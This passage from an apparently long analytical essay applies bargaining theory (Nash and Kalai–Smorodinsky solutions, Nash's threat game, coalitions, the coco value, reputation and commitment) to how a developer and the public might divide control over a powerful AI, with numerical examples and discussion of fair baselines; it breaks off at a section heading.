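If the developer's fallback rises from 0.90 to 0.92, its share of the total rises from 0.94 to 0.95 and the public's falls from 0.06 to 0.05. If the public's fallback rises from 0.02 to 0.04 instead, the developer gets 0.93 and the public 0.07. In both cases, the party whose fallback improves gains half the amount of the improvement. Its share of the surplus stays at 50%, so the change is visible only in its share of the total.

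The direction of this effect doesn't depend on transferable utility. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that the best-known rules give a party a higher payoff when its fallback improves and everything else stays fixed. Bossert lists the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions among the rules with this property, which is called disagreement-point monotonicity. Thomson also considered a stronger condition, that nobody else should gain from the improvement, which the rules don't generally meet. With two parties and an efficient agreement, one side can gain only at the other's expense, so the stronger condition matters only if the public is divided.

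Disagreement-point monotonicity gives both sides a reason to invest in their fallbacks even if they fully expect to agree. A developer might spend money on being able to replace outside contractors whom it intends to keep. With transferable utility, such a project pays off if it costs less than half of what it adds to the developer's fallback payoff.

A better fallback for the developer also leaves less to divide, so the divisions under the two rules can't differ by as much. The table uses the square-root example, with the public's fallback at 0.

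| Developer's fallback | Nash: developer's share of the total | Kalai–Smorodinsky: developer's share of the total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.809 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.9967 | 0.9962 | 0.0005 |

The choice of rule therefore affects the developer's share of the total least when the developer is strongest. For an analyst who is unsure whether the developer's fallback is 0.85 or 0.90, that uncertainty matters more than the choice of rule.

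The public might see the choice of rule differently, because it gets about 15% more control under Kalai–Smorodinsky than under Nash. In every row, the developer gets 67% of what is open to negotiation under Nash and 62% under Kalai–Smorodinsky. These percentages stay constant because the public starts from zero, where its utility curve is steepest. If the public starts with some control, its curve is nearly straight over a small enough surplus, and both rules split that surplus almost equally. With the public's fallback of 0.02 restored and the same square-root utility, the developer's share of the total is already about 0.9444 under Nash and 0.9438 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

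### Unequal weights

If the parties aren't equally good at bargaining, one can drop symmetry and keep Nash's other three conditions. This leads to the weighted Nash solution, which maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p),

where p is the developer's weight, between 0 and 1. It is the same p that Mohseni calls bargaining power. With transferable utility, the gains are in the ratio p to 1 − p, so the developer's share of the surplus is p and its share of the total is

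x = d₁ + p(1 − d₁ − d₂).

The formula doesn't specify the source of the weight p. One possible source is greater patience, whose effect a model of alternating offers can make precise. The developer's ability to deploy alone shouldn't affect the weight, because the fallback already includes it. An analyst who set p at 0.90 because the developer can secure 0.90 alone would count the same advantage twice and give the developer 0.972 of the total.

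Weights give another way to see why diminishing returns hurt the public. Because a square root is an exponent of one half, maximizing (x − 0.90)√(1 − x) is the same as maximizing a weighted product in which the public has proportional returns, with a weight of two thirds for the developer and one third for the public. An observer who saw only the outcome couldn't tell whether the public had sharply diminishing returns or bargained badly.

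### When the division changes the total

So far, the parties have divided a fixed total. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) compares bargaining rules when the split affects the total. One firm, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI model. Another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular field. They first agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist then decides how much to invest in the model, and after that the specialist decides how much to improve it. Revenue rises with the model's final performance, and each firm pays its own costs.

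A firm with a larger share of the revenue invests more, so taking too much from the other firm can backfire. Suppose each firm's costs grow with the square of the improvement it makes, and the specialist's costs are half the generalist's for the same improvement. A generalist that could dictate the terms would take only two thirds of the revenue, because a larger share would leave the specialist too little reason to invest. The formulas of Laufer and colleagues then give these divisions:

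| Rule | Generalist's share of the revenue |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian (equal profits) | 42% |
| Nash | 38% |
| Largest combined profit | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 30% |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules now differ by almost eight percentage points. At the Nash solution, the generalist makes 81% of its highest possible profit and the specialist only 62% of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalizes these percentages at about 70% by moving revenue to the specialist.

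Laufer and colleagues also find that the firms share revenue under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, even when one firm has far higher costs than the other. They attribute this to the specialist's power to walk away, which would keep the product off the market if there is only one specialist. Their generalist gets nothing if the talks fail, so it resembles a developer that can't deploy alone. This leaves more to negotiate than when the developer has a fallback payoff of 0.90, so the choice of rule has more effect.

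### One public or nine

Treating the public as one party matters more than the choice between the two rules. Suppose the public is instead nine identical groups, each with a ninth of the public's fallback of 0.02, and any deal needs the consent of all nine groups and the developer. The Nash solution then maximizes the product of ten gains that add up to 0.08. The product is largest when the gains are equal, so each party gains 0.008.

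| | Public as one party | Public as nine parties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the surplus | 50% | 10% |
| Developer's share of the total | 0.94 | 0.908 |
| Public's share of the total, all groups together | 0.06 | 0.092 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same numbers, since each of the ten parties could gain at most 0.08. With n groups, the developer gets 0.90 + 0.08/(n + 1) of the total, so its share would fall to 0.9008 with 99 groups.

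By this calculation, the nine groups would lose a third of their combined payoff if they bargained as one, whereas trade unions are meant to make their members better off. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox after John Harsanyi, who pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse as a member of a bargaining coalition than alone. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extend the Nash solution to coalitions and find that forming one doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but can in other situations.

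A common explanation is that a coalition gives up some of its members' "rights to talk". Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines this as the right to make a proposal. In an earlier model, each coalition had the same chance of having its proposal put to the others, whatever its size, so merging cut the nine groups' chance from nine in ten to one in two. Vidal-Puga changes the model so that a coalition's chance is proportional to its size. In the running example, the united public would then get 90% of the surplus and 0.092 of the total, the same as the nine groups get separately. This is the weighted Nash solution with a weight of 0.1 for the developer.

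Vidal-Puga also tests the change on a three-person example in which two players can team up against a third. Each of the two can earn 1 alone.

| What the two can earn as a pair | Payoff of each if they bargain separately | If they team up, with equal chances for each coalition | If they team up, with chances proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

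With equal chances, teaming up benefits the pair only in the first row, where they can produce something together that they can't produce apart. With proportional chances, it benefits them in both rows. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the paper, shows that the paradox disappears for all convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one.

The drop in the developer's share from 0.94 to 0.908 is real only if each of the nine groups has its own veto. If a treaty needs ratification by nine governments, any of them can block the whole deal, so the developer has to satisfy each one. Merging the nine vetoes into one would then reduce the public's share. But if an analyst merely describes the same public in more detail, the negotiation hasn't changed, and the lower figure is an artefact of giving each listed group an equal share of the surplus.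 By the same method, a developer that sent nine subsidiaries to bargain with a united public could claim 90% of the surplus and 0.972 of the total.

Most groups within a public probably don't have a veto. When the fine-tuning game has several specialists, for instance, one specialist's refusal doesn't stop the others from making a deal. And suppliers of the same help would undercut one another, as in Mohseni's model.

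Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, show how to calculate the cases in between. Their solution still maximizes the product of gains over individual fallbacks, but it excludes any agreement that some subgroup would abandon because all its members could do better by leaving together. Unlike an individual's fallback, what a subgroup could get by leaving affects the outcome only if the parties would otherwise have chosen an agreement that the subgroup would reject.

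Suppose, for example, that the developer and any eight of the nine groups could secure 0.995 of the total without the ninth. No group can then get more than 0.005, because otherwise the rest would leave it out. The nine groups together get at most 0.045, which leaves the developer at least 0.955 of the total, or 69% of the surplus. The developer would get only 0.94 if the public were united, so it benefits from the public being divided in this case.

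This result assumes that the developer can offer the eight groups any terms it likes. In the fuller version of Vohra and Ray's theory, a breakaway subgroup must divide its gains by the same rule as everyone else. The developer would then get only about 0.909 by leaving with eight groups, so threatening to leave would barely improve on 0.908. A developer that can make selective side deals is in a much stronger position than one that must treat all its partners alike.

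Uniting may also change how the public bargains, an effect that none of these formulas include. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) models a group whose members disagree about what to accept and don't know how firm the other side is. Every member favours more aggressive offers than it would make alone, because the group learns from the response how far the other side will go, which reduces disagreement among members. A united public might therefore demand more than nine separate groups would, at a greater risk of ending up with its fallback of 0.02.

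## Letting both sides choose their threats

So far, the parties' fallbacks have been fixed. With transferable utility, however, the developer gains as much from lowering the public's fallback by 0.01 as from raising its own by 0.01. A side may therefore benefit from committing to an action that would make a breakdown worse for the other side, even if it would hurt both.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the bargaining problem to such threats. The game has two stages:

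1. Each side commits to what it will do if the talks fail, without knowing the other side's choice. The two threats together determine the fallback.
2. The parties divide the total by the Nash solution, starting from that fallback.

In the model, the parties always agree in the second stage, so nobody carries out a threat. Threats matter only because they change the fallback.

### A contest over the difference

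As before, the Nash solution gives the developer its fallback plus half the surplus. If d_D and d_P are the fallbacks of the developer and the public, the developer's share of the total is

(1 + d_D − d_P)/2.

The public gets the rest, (1 − d_D + d_P)/2. Threats therefore affect the division only through d_D − d_P, the developer's lead over the public if the talks fail. The developer wants this lead to be as large as possible, and the public wants it as small as possible. This makes the threat stage a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even though both can gain from an agreement.

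Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, use this to simplify the calculation. They replace each pair of fallback payoffs with the difference between them and solve the resulting zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved that such a game always has one number that the developer can guarantee as its lead and that the public can prevent it from exceeding. Either side may have to randomize between threats to do so.

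A threat is therefore also worth making if it would hurt the other side more than the threatener. If carrying it out would lower the threatener's payoff by c and the other side's by h, the threat raises the threatener's share of the total by (h − c)/2.

### Four ways for the talks to fail

Suppose the developer can deploy alone in two ways. Under exclusive deployment, it uses the AI for its own ends and otherwise leaves the public alone. Under punitive deployment, it also diverts some of the AI's capacity to harming the public, for example by cutting off services people rely on. The public can acquiesce, or it can obstruct the developer through actions such as strikes and seizures of data centres. The numbers are again illustrative. Each cell gives the developer's fallback, then the public's.

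| | Public acquiesces | Public obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deployment | 0.90, 0.02 | 0.60, −0.05 |
| Punitive deployment | 0.80, −0.30 | 0.42, −0.33 |

A payoff of zero here means the public has no control over the AI but keeps what it already owns. A negative payoff means the public also loses some of what it owns.

The developer's lead in each case is:

| | Public acquiesces | Public obstructs |
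|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deployment | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Punitive deployment | 1.10 | 0.75 |

Punitive deployment increases the developer's lead whatever the public does, from 0.88 to 1.10 without obstruction and from 0.65 to 0.75 with it. Obstruction reduces the lead whatever the developer does. In equilibrium, the developer therefore threatens punitive deployment and the public threatens obstruction. The lead is then 0.75, so the developer gets (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 of the total and the public gets 0.125.

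The developer now gets less than 0.90, which seemed to be its minimum but assumed that the public would acquiesce. If the public has committed to obstruction, a developer that left the talks would get 0.60 at best. The surplus has also grown from 0.08 to 0.91, because a breakdown would now destroy almost everything. Threats change the developer's share of the total, but each side still gets half of the surplus.

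If there were no agreement to influence, each party would do the opposite of what it threatens. The developer would prefer exclusive deployment, which gives it 0.90 instead of 0.80 if the public acquiesces and 0.60 instead of 0.42 if the public obstructs. The public would prefer to acquiesce in either case. The result would be the original fallback, with 0.90 for the developer and 0.02 for the public.

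What each side can guarantee itself can't replace the threat game, because the two guarantees assume the developer deploys in two different ways at once. The developer can guarantee itself 0.60 by deploying exclusively. The public can guarantee itself −0.30 by acquiescing, but that figure assumes the developer deploys punitively. Splitting the rest equally would give the developer 0.95 of the total. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer Nash's approach because it counts how much a threat hurts the side that makes it. In one of their examples, they make a player's threat hurt that player by 1 more without changing what either player can guarantee. The player's payoff drops from 3 to 2.5 under Nash's approach but stays at 3.5 if only the guarantees are used.

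A law could reduce the developer's share without making punitive deployment impossible, if the penalties were large enough. If new penalties lowered the developer's payoff for punitive deployment against obstruction from 0.42 to 0.30, its lead would be 0.63. Exclusive deployment gives a lead of 0.65, so the developer would switch to threatening exclusive deployment, and its share of the total would fall to 0.825.

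### When only one side can threaten

The result depends heavily on which side can commit to its threat. If bargaining breaks down, a side that can't commit does what suits it best, so the developer would deploy exclusively and the public would acquiesce.

| Who can commit to a threat | Developer's share of the total | Public's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only the public | 0.825 | 0.175 |
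| Only the developer | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Both sides | 0.875 | 0.125 |

If only the developer can commit, it gets more than the total value of controlling the AI. The public gives up all control and also hands over 0.05 out of what it already owns, perhaps in money, land or tax exemptions. The public accepts because it would otherwise get −0.30. If it has nothing to hand over, the developer can get at most 1 and the public gets 0.

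The public does better when both sides can threaten than when neither can, even though punitive deployment would hurt it badly. Under punitive deployment, obstruction would lower the developer's payoff by 0.38 and the public's by only 0.03, so it is a very efficient threat. With other numbers, the public could easily do better without threats.

If only one side obeyed a ban on threats, that side would do worse than in the equilibrium. The public would lose 0.175 by giving up obstruction, and the developer would lose 0.05 by giving up punitive deployment. A developer might lack that threat anyway if its AI refused to carry it out, as Anthropic's constitution would presumably require of Claude.

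### When obstruction stops hurting

The public's bargaining position depends on its ability to hurt the developer. Suppose the developer becomes better protected, so that obstruction reduces its payoff by only a fraction of the amount in the original table, while the public's payoffs stay the same.

| Damage from obstruction, compared with the original table | Public's best threat | Developer's share of the total | Public's share of the total |
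|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Obstruct | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 50% | Obstruct | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 25% | Obstruct | 1.018 | −0.018 |
| 0% | Acquiesce | 1.05 | −0.05 |

In the last row, obstruction would lower the public's payoff but not the developer's, so it would only increase the developer's lead. The public can commit to obstruction but has no reason to, so the outcome is the same as if only the developer could commit.

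The public stops benefiting from threats well before that. Once the damage falls below about 66% of its original level, the public gets less than the 0.06 it would get if neither side could threaten. Below about 34%, its share is negative. If the losses people can impose shrink relative to the AI's output, as Mohseni assumes, the public might gain from threats early on and lose from them later. This would give the public a reason to seek an agreement while obstruction still works.

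### The coco value

The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai reached the same formula by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its payoff and the other's, so their interests are opposed. A player's coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the player's payoff in the zero-sum solution of the competitive part. In the running example, an agreement worth 1 gives each side 0.50, and the competitive part moves 0.375 from the public to the developer. This again leaves the developer with 0.875 and the public with 0.125.

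Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, illustrate the coco value with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with demand for 40 hot dogs a day and a beach with demand for 100. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2. If both go to the beach, they share the customers and earn $50 and $100. The most they can earn together is $240, or $120 each, with vendor 1 at the airport and vendor 2 at the beach. In the competitive part, both choose the beach, where vendor 2 is $50 ahead, so half that lead, $25, moves from vendor 1 to vendor 2. This gives coco values of $95 and $145. Vendor 1 earns only $40 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it $55 a day to stay there.

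The vendors' threats are easy to believe because both would go to the beach if there were no deal, but the developer and the public threaten actions that neither would otherwise take.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that several older theories of threats give the same answer when utility is transferable, meaning that players can pay each other. The theories use different rules for dividing gains, but in this case they all raise both players' payoffs by the same amount.

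Kalai and Kalai also show that the coco value is the only solution that meets five conditions:

- The players obtain the largest possible total.
- A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome also gets a higher value.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- Adding an option that is just a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
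- Giving a player a new option never lowers that player's value.

The last condition fails in ordinary non-cooperative games, where a new option can make a player worse off. Kalai and Kalai defend it for an arbitrator, arguing that an arbitrator should at least not punish players for revealing what they can do. An arbitrator who accepts the condition can't give the developer a worse outcome for having the option of punitive deployment, and many people would find that morally objectionable.

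The theory also covers private information, which a developer is likely to have about its own AI. Suppose the beach has demand for 200 hot dogs on sunny days and none on cloudy days, and the two are equally likely. If neither vendor knows the weather in advance, their average payoffs and the coco value of $95 and $145 are the same as before. If only vendor 1 knows it, Kalai and Kalai calculate a coco value of $115 and $145. Vendor 1's knowledge raises what the vendors can earn together by $20, and vendor 1 gets the whole $20. This works only if everyone can check afterwards what the weather was. A developer's claim about how its AI would perform in a conflict might never be checked in this way.

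### Spoilers and divided opponents

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the analysis to many players in *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), an earlier version of their paper. For each possible group, they calculate the largest lead it could secure over everyone else. A player's value is the average lead of all the groups the player belongs to, with each group size given the same total weight.

In one example, four players get 1 each unless player 1 reduces everyone's payoff to zero. Player 1's value is 1.5, and each of the others gets about 0.83. With two players, the same power adds nothing to player 1's value, because carrying out the threat would lower each player's payoff by 1. As the number of players grows, player 1's value approaches a quarter of the total.

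Uniting doesn't protect the other three players. If they bargained as one player, they would have 3 to lose while player 1 would have only 1, and the two-player formula would give player 1 half the total of 4. This is another case of the joint-bargaining paradox.

Kohlberg and Neyman apply this to an official whose approval a large number of people need to produce anything. The position is worth 25% of what they produce. If there are two officials, their positions are together worth 42% when both must approve, but only 8.5% when either one's approval is enough. If the expected penalty for refusing without good reason equals half of the lost output, the single official's share falls from 25% to about 6%. This suggests that people can weaken a developer or government agency they all depend on by creating an alternative to it or by penalizing it for abusing its position.

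### Threats under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

In 1978, Kalai and Rosenthal applied the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in the second stage of the threat game. With transferable utility and unlimited payments, the result is the same as Nash's. In equilibrium, each side's largest possible gain is 0.91, so giving both the same fraction of it gives them equal gains.

The rules give different results if the public can't pay out of existing holdings, which limits the developer to at most 1. The table shows the developer's share of the total for each pair of threats in that case.

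| Threats | Nash rule | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deployment, acquiescence | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Exclusive deployment, obstruction | 0.825 | 0.812 |
| Punitive deployment, acquiescence | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Punitive deployment, obstruction | 0.875 | 0.774 |

The public still threatens obstruction under both rules. The developer's best reply under the Nash rule is punitive deployment, which gives it 0.875. Its best reply under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is exclusive deployment, which gives it 0.812, because threatening punitive deployment would lower its own payoff.

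If the developer threatens punitive deployment and the public threatens obstruction, for example, an agreement could raise the public's payoff from −0.33 to as much as 0.58, a gain of 0.91, and the developer's from 0.42 to as much as 1, a gain of 0.58. The rule gives each side about 61% of its largest possible gain, which favours the public because it has more to gain. Pushing the public further below zero increases what it could gain from an agreement without increasing the most the developer could get. The choice between the rules can therefore change which threats the parties make, so it matters more once threats are possible.

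In another approach, the rule itself selects the disagreement outcome. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2011), in *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, extend the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to problems with no given fallback. Their solution picks both a compromise and a disagreement outcome that can serve as the compromise's reference point. In the working-paper version, the disagreement outcome is what happens if the parties don't accept the compromise.

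They build on Vartiainen's *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (2007), which did the same for the Nash solution by choosing both the agreement and the reference point to maximize the product of the gains. If the four breakdowns in the running example are the only candidates for the reference point, Vartiainen's rule selects punitive deployment against obstruction and gives the developer 0.875. The rule selects this breakdown because it is the most wasteful, so the match with Nash's game is a coincidence. Neither approach describes parties competing over threats, so they are more useful to an arbitrator who needs a reference point than to an analyst who wants to predict what a developer will threaten.

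### Why carry out a threat that hurts?

Nash's game assumes that both sides are bound by their threats. If the talks failed and the public obstructed, the developer would get 0.42 by carrying out its threat and 0.60 by not doing so. The public has less reason to abandon its threat, because ending its obstruction against a punitive developer would gain it only 0.03. If the public's threat is credible and the developer's is not, the developer gets 0.825 of the total instead of 0.875.

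In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes the same problem in nuclear deterrence. Saying that one will fight doesn't make it true, and even a true declaration may not convince anyone. Nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. A country that obviously doesn't want war therefore has to show that it would have no choice but to fight.

A threat that is only partly credible still has some value. If the public is sure to obstruct and thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would carry out punitive deployment, the developer's expected lead is 0.70, halfway between 0.65 and 0.75. Its share of the total is then 0.85.

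Kohlberg and Neyman think threats can matter even if non-cooperative game theory treats them as not credible. In their main example, player 1 can accept an outcome of 1 for itself and 5 for player 2, or reduce both payoffs to zero. A purely competitive analysis disregards the second option because it would make player 1 worse off. Under Nash's solution, each player gets 3. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that negotiators can't ignore such a threat, even if nobody states it. This seems right as a description of many negotiations, but it doesn't explain why the threatened side should give in rather than assume the threat won't be carried out.

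Researchers have tried to answer this by modelling the negotiations themselves. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (1997), Houba and Bolt have the parties take turns making offers, with a risk that the talks break down. They study this model with and without commitment to threats. Both versions give different results from the standard models. Houba and Bolt recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they conclude the standard analysis makes implicitly.

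*Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) studies talks in which the parties can hurt each other between offers, as a union does when it strikes during wage negotiations. Neither side can commit to a threat in advance, so each carries one out only if doing so improves what it can expect later. A small improvement may be enough. Suppose the developer gives the current period 5% of the weight in its decisions and all later periods 95%. Punishing an obstructive public for one period lowers the developer's payoff in that period by 0.18, or 0.009 after weighting. The developer will therefore punish if backing down would reduce its later payoff by about 0.01.

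Such games usually have many equilibria. Some involve long delays, and in some the parties never agree, even though both know everything relevant. In at least one equilibrium, neither side threatens anything it wouldn't do anyway. In the running example, this means one side threatens only to deploy exclusively and the other only to acquiesce. Without commitment, the theory allows threats to shape the bargain but doesn't imply that they will.

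### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) narrows down the possible outcomes by assuming a small chance that either side is stubborn, meaning that it follows a fixed strategy regardless of its interests. Such a party might demand the share from Nash's threat game and carry out the corresponding threat until the other side gives in. Rational parties can imitate stubborn ones, so the talks become a war of attrition.

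Suppose the developer demands 0.875 and deploys punitively while it waits. The public obstructs and demands 0.20, which would leave the developer 0.80. While this lasts, the public receives −0.33 instead of the 0.125 on offer, so it loses 0.455 by waiting. The developer receives 0.42 instead of 0.80, so it loses 0.38. Each side would get 0.075 more if the other gave in than if it gave in itself.

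Waiting hurts the public more than the developer, so the public will hold out only if it thinks the developer is quite likely to give in soon. Each moment the developer doesn't give in is therefore strong evidence that it is stubborn, and its reputation for stubbornness grows faster than the public's. If stubborn parties are very rare, even a small advantage in how fast reputation grows makes the public give in almost at once.

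If the developer made the same demand but only deployed exclusively, the public would lose 0.175 by waiting and the developer would lose 0.20, so the developer would give in. Demanding too much would also fail. If the developer demanded 0.95 and deployed punitively against an obstructive public that asked for only its equilibrium share of 0.125, the public would have the advantage.

Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chance that either side is stubborn shrinks to zero, both sides' expected payoffs approach those in Nash's threat game. This holds even if stubborn parties can follow complicated strategies that respond to the other side. The result requires enforceable contracts, actions that both sides can observe, and equal impatience. An elected government facing a well-funded developer may well be the more impatient party.

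Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, provide a further foundation by developing a suggestion that Nash made in 1953 but didn't pursue. They apply the same reasoning to a game that can go on forever, where the parties can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-shot game.

These results apply best to threats that a party can carry out gradually, such as strikes, export controls or restrictions on access to a model. They are less convincing for a deployment that would permanently settle who controls the AI. A developer that could take control in one step would have no later rounds in which to benefit from a reputation, so it would need some other way to make its punitive threat believable.

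### When commitments collide

AI systems might provide that other way. In a 2026 model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs may be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. For example, a developer could fine-tune an AI to follow a certain bargaining policy, and the other side could use interpretability tools to verify that it does. Delegating negotiations to such an AI might solve the developer's credibility problem but would create another problem.

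In Nash's game, the parties commit only to threats and then divide the total by a rule they both follow. In DiGiovanni's model, they can also commit to demands before the bargaining begins. If one AI commits to demanding 50% of a resource and the other 70%, the demands exceed the whole, and each AI follows the policy it chose in case bargaining failed, which may be conflict.

The running example shows how easily this could happen. If each side wrongly expects to be the only one making a threat but otherwise calculates correctly, the developer demands 1.05 and the public demands 0.175. These demands total 1.225, but only 1 is available. If both sides have made their demands and threats irrevocable, the developer ends up with 0.42 and the public with −0.33.

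DiGiovanni's parties don't have to commit all at once or unconditionally. An AI could promise to insist on everything if it can prove the other side will give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. It could also avoid learning about the other side's commitments until it has made its own. If the other side knows this, it has less reason to commit early to an extreme demand, since the demand can't influence an AI that doesn't know about it. But if both sides do this, neither learns about the other's demand in time to adjust.

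DiGiovanni assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, and leaves out reputation and the strategic choices of the AIs' human developers. The model doesn't assume that the parties will reach an equilibrium or predict each other's commitments accurately. Nash's game does assume an equilibrium, so the developer gets 0.875 if each side correctly anticipates the other's threat and both accept the resulting division.

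A small risk of collision can make a threat unprofitable. Suppose the public is certain to obstruct, and failed talks would lead to the worst outcome, in which the developer gets 0.42. Threatening punitive deployment raises the developer's share of the total from 0.825 to 0.875 if the talks succeed. If the threat adds more than an 11% chance of failure, the developer does better without it. The public can tolerate a larger added risk, up to about 38%, because obstruction raises its share from −0.05 to 0.125 when the developer is certain to threaten punitive deployment.

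## Deciding which threats should count

Nash's threat game describes what two determined parties would get. But a developer, government or arbitrator who uses a bargaining solution to set an AI's objectives has to choose which fallback payoffs to use, and these don't have to be the ones that threats would produce. This choice matters much more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. In the running example, four sets of fallback payoffs that people might seriously defend give the developer from 0.225 to 0.94 of the total.

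### The trumpeter and the pianist

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other by playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives these payoffs:

| | Pianist | Trumpeter |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pianist plays | 1 | 2/9 |
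| Only the trumpeter plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |

The neighbours can take turns, so they have to decide how many evenings each gets. Braithwaite's fallback was that both play at once. This is the worst outcome for the pianist, but the trumpeter prefers it to silence and can therefore hold out for more. With this fallback, the trumpeter gets 93% of the evenings under the Nash rule and 64% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If silence were the fallback, the trumpeter would get 69% and 56% respectively. Braithwaite favoured a different rule, which also gives the trumpeter more evenings than the pianist.

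The trumpeter gets the extra evenings only because noise bothers the pianist more. John Rawls objected that dividing things by threat advantage isn't a conception of justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his argument that a fair agreement between free and equal people must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls put political power and wealth in the same category as threats.

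It is harder to explain what is wrong with threat advantage, because wage negotiations also reward the side that can better withstand a breakdown, and few people would call every such bargain unjust. But Rawls was concerned with the basic terms on which people live together, and the objectives of an AI that could control most of what matters to people seem closer to those terms than to a pay dispute.

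Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, kept the bargaining but restricted where it could start. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes his reason: fair procedures lead to an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position". Gauthier rejected both the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from what people would get without cooperating and Harsanyi's proposal to start from the threats. He required instead that nobody enter the bargaining with anything gained by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso and traced it to John Locke's requirement that people who take resources leave "enough, and as good" for others.

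### Four baselines for one bargain

In the running example, Harsanyi's starting point corresponds to the fallback from the threat game, with payoffs of 0.42 and −0.33. Buchanan's is the original fallback, in which each side only serves itself.

Another possible baseline is zero for both sides. Neither then has any prior claim to control over the AI, whatever it could seize.

One could also start from the positions the two sides held before anyone built the AI, which is close to the baseline Mohseni uses for the public. Suppose the developer needs 0.05 of the total to be as well off as it was then, and the public needs 0.60.

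| Baseline | Developer's and public's fallbacks | Surplus | Developer's share of the total | Public's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen threats | 0.42, −0.33 | 0.91 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Each side only serves itself | 0.90, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Zero for both | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Positions before the AI | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.775 |

The developer gets half of the surplus in every row, so reporting only that share would hide the whole disagreement.

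The pre-AI result depends heavily on the estimate of 0.60. If the estimate were 0.20, as in the earlier example with resources five times as productive, the developer would get 0.425 of the total and the public 0.575.

Gauthier's proviso seems to point to the pre-AI baseline, but it is hard to apply to both sides at once. Gauthier asks what each party would have if the other were absent. Without the developer, the public would still have its old position, worth 0.60, while a developer that already had its AI might have 0.90 without the public. These claims add up to 1.50, so no agreement can satisfy both. Using the pre-AI baseline means deciding that the developer's ability to replace the public doesn't count as part of its starting position.

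The zero baseline looks neutral because it gives each side half, even though the public may include billions of people and the developer may be one company. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong (2013) uses the example of a negotiation between a galactic republic and a slug. Armstrong argues that giving their preferences equal weight makes little sense because the republic combines the preferences of countless individuals. In the running example, the same argument favours the public, which is the weaker party.

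Armstrong also notes that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the default, or status quo. A threat would leave the other side worse off than the default, and an offer would leave it better off. Suppose the developer says it will deploy alone unless the public accepts 0.06. This is an offer if the default is exclusive deployment, which would leave the public with 0.02, but a threat if the default is the public's position before the AI. An arbitrator who promises to ignore threats therefore still has to choose a default.

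Excluding all threats can hurt the weaker side, because obstruction is the public's best source of leverage. An arbitrator could count obstruction but exclude punitive deployment, which would give the public 0.175.

Gauthier's proviso offers some support for this apparent favouritism. It lets people make others worse off when they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. A public that strikes to protect what it had before the AI could appeal to this exception. The exception wouldn't cover a developer that cuts off services to get a better deal, or a public that strikes to get more than it had before. People could easily disagree, though, about when a strike stops being defensive.

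### Counting only sincere threats

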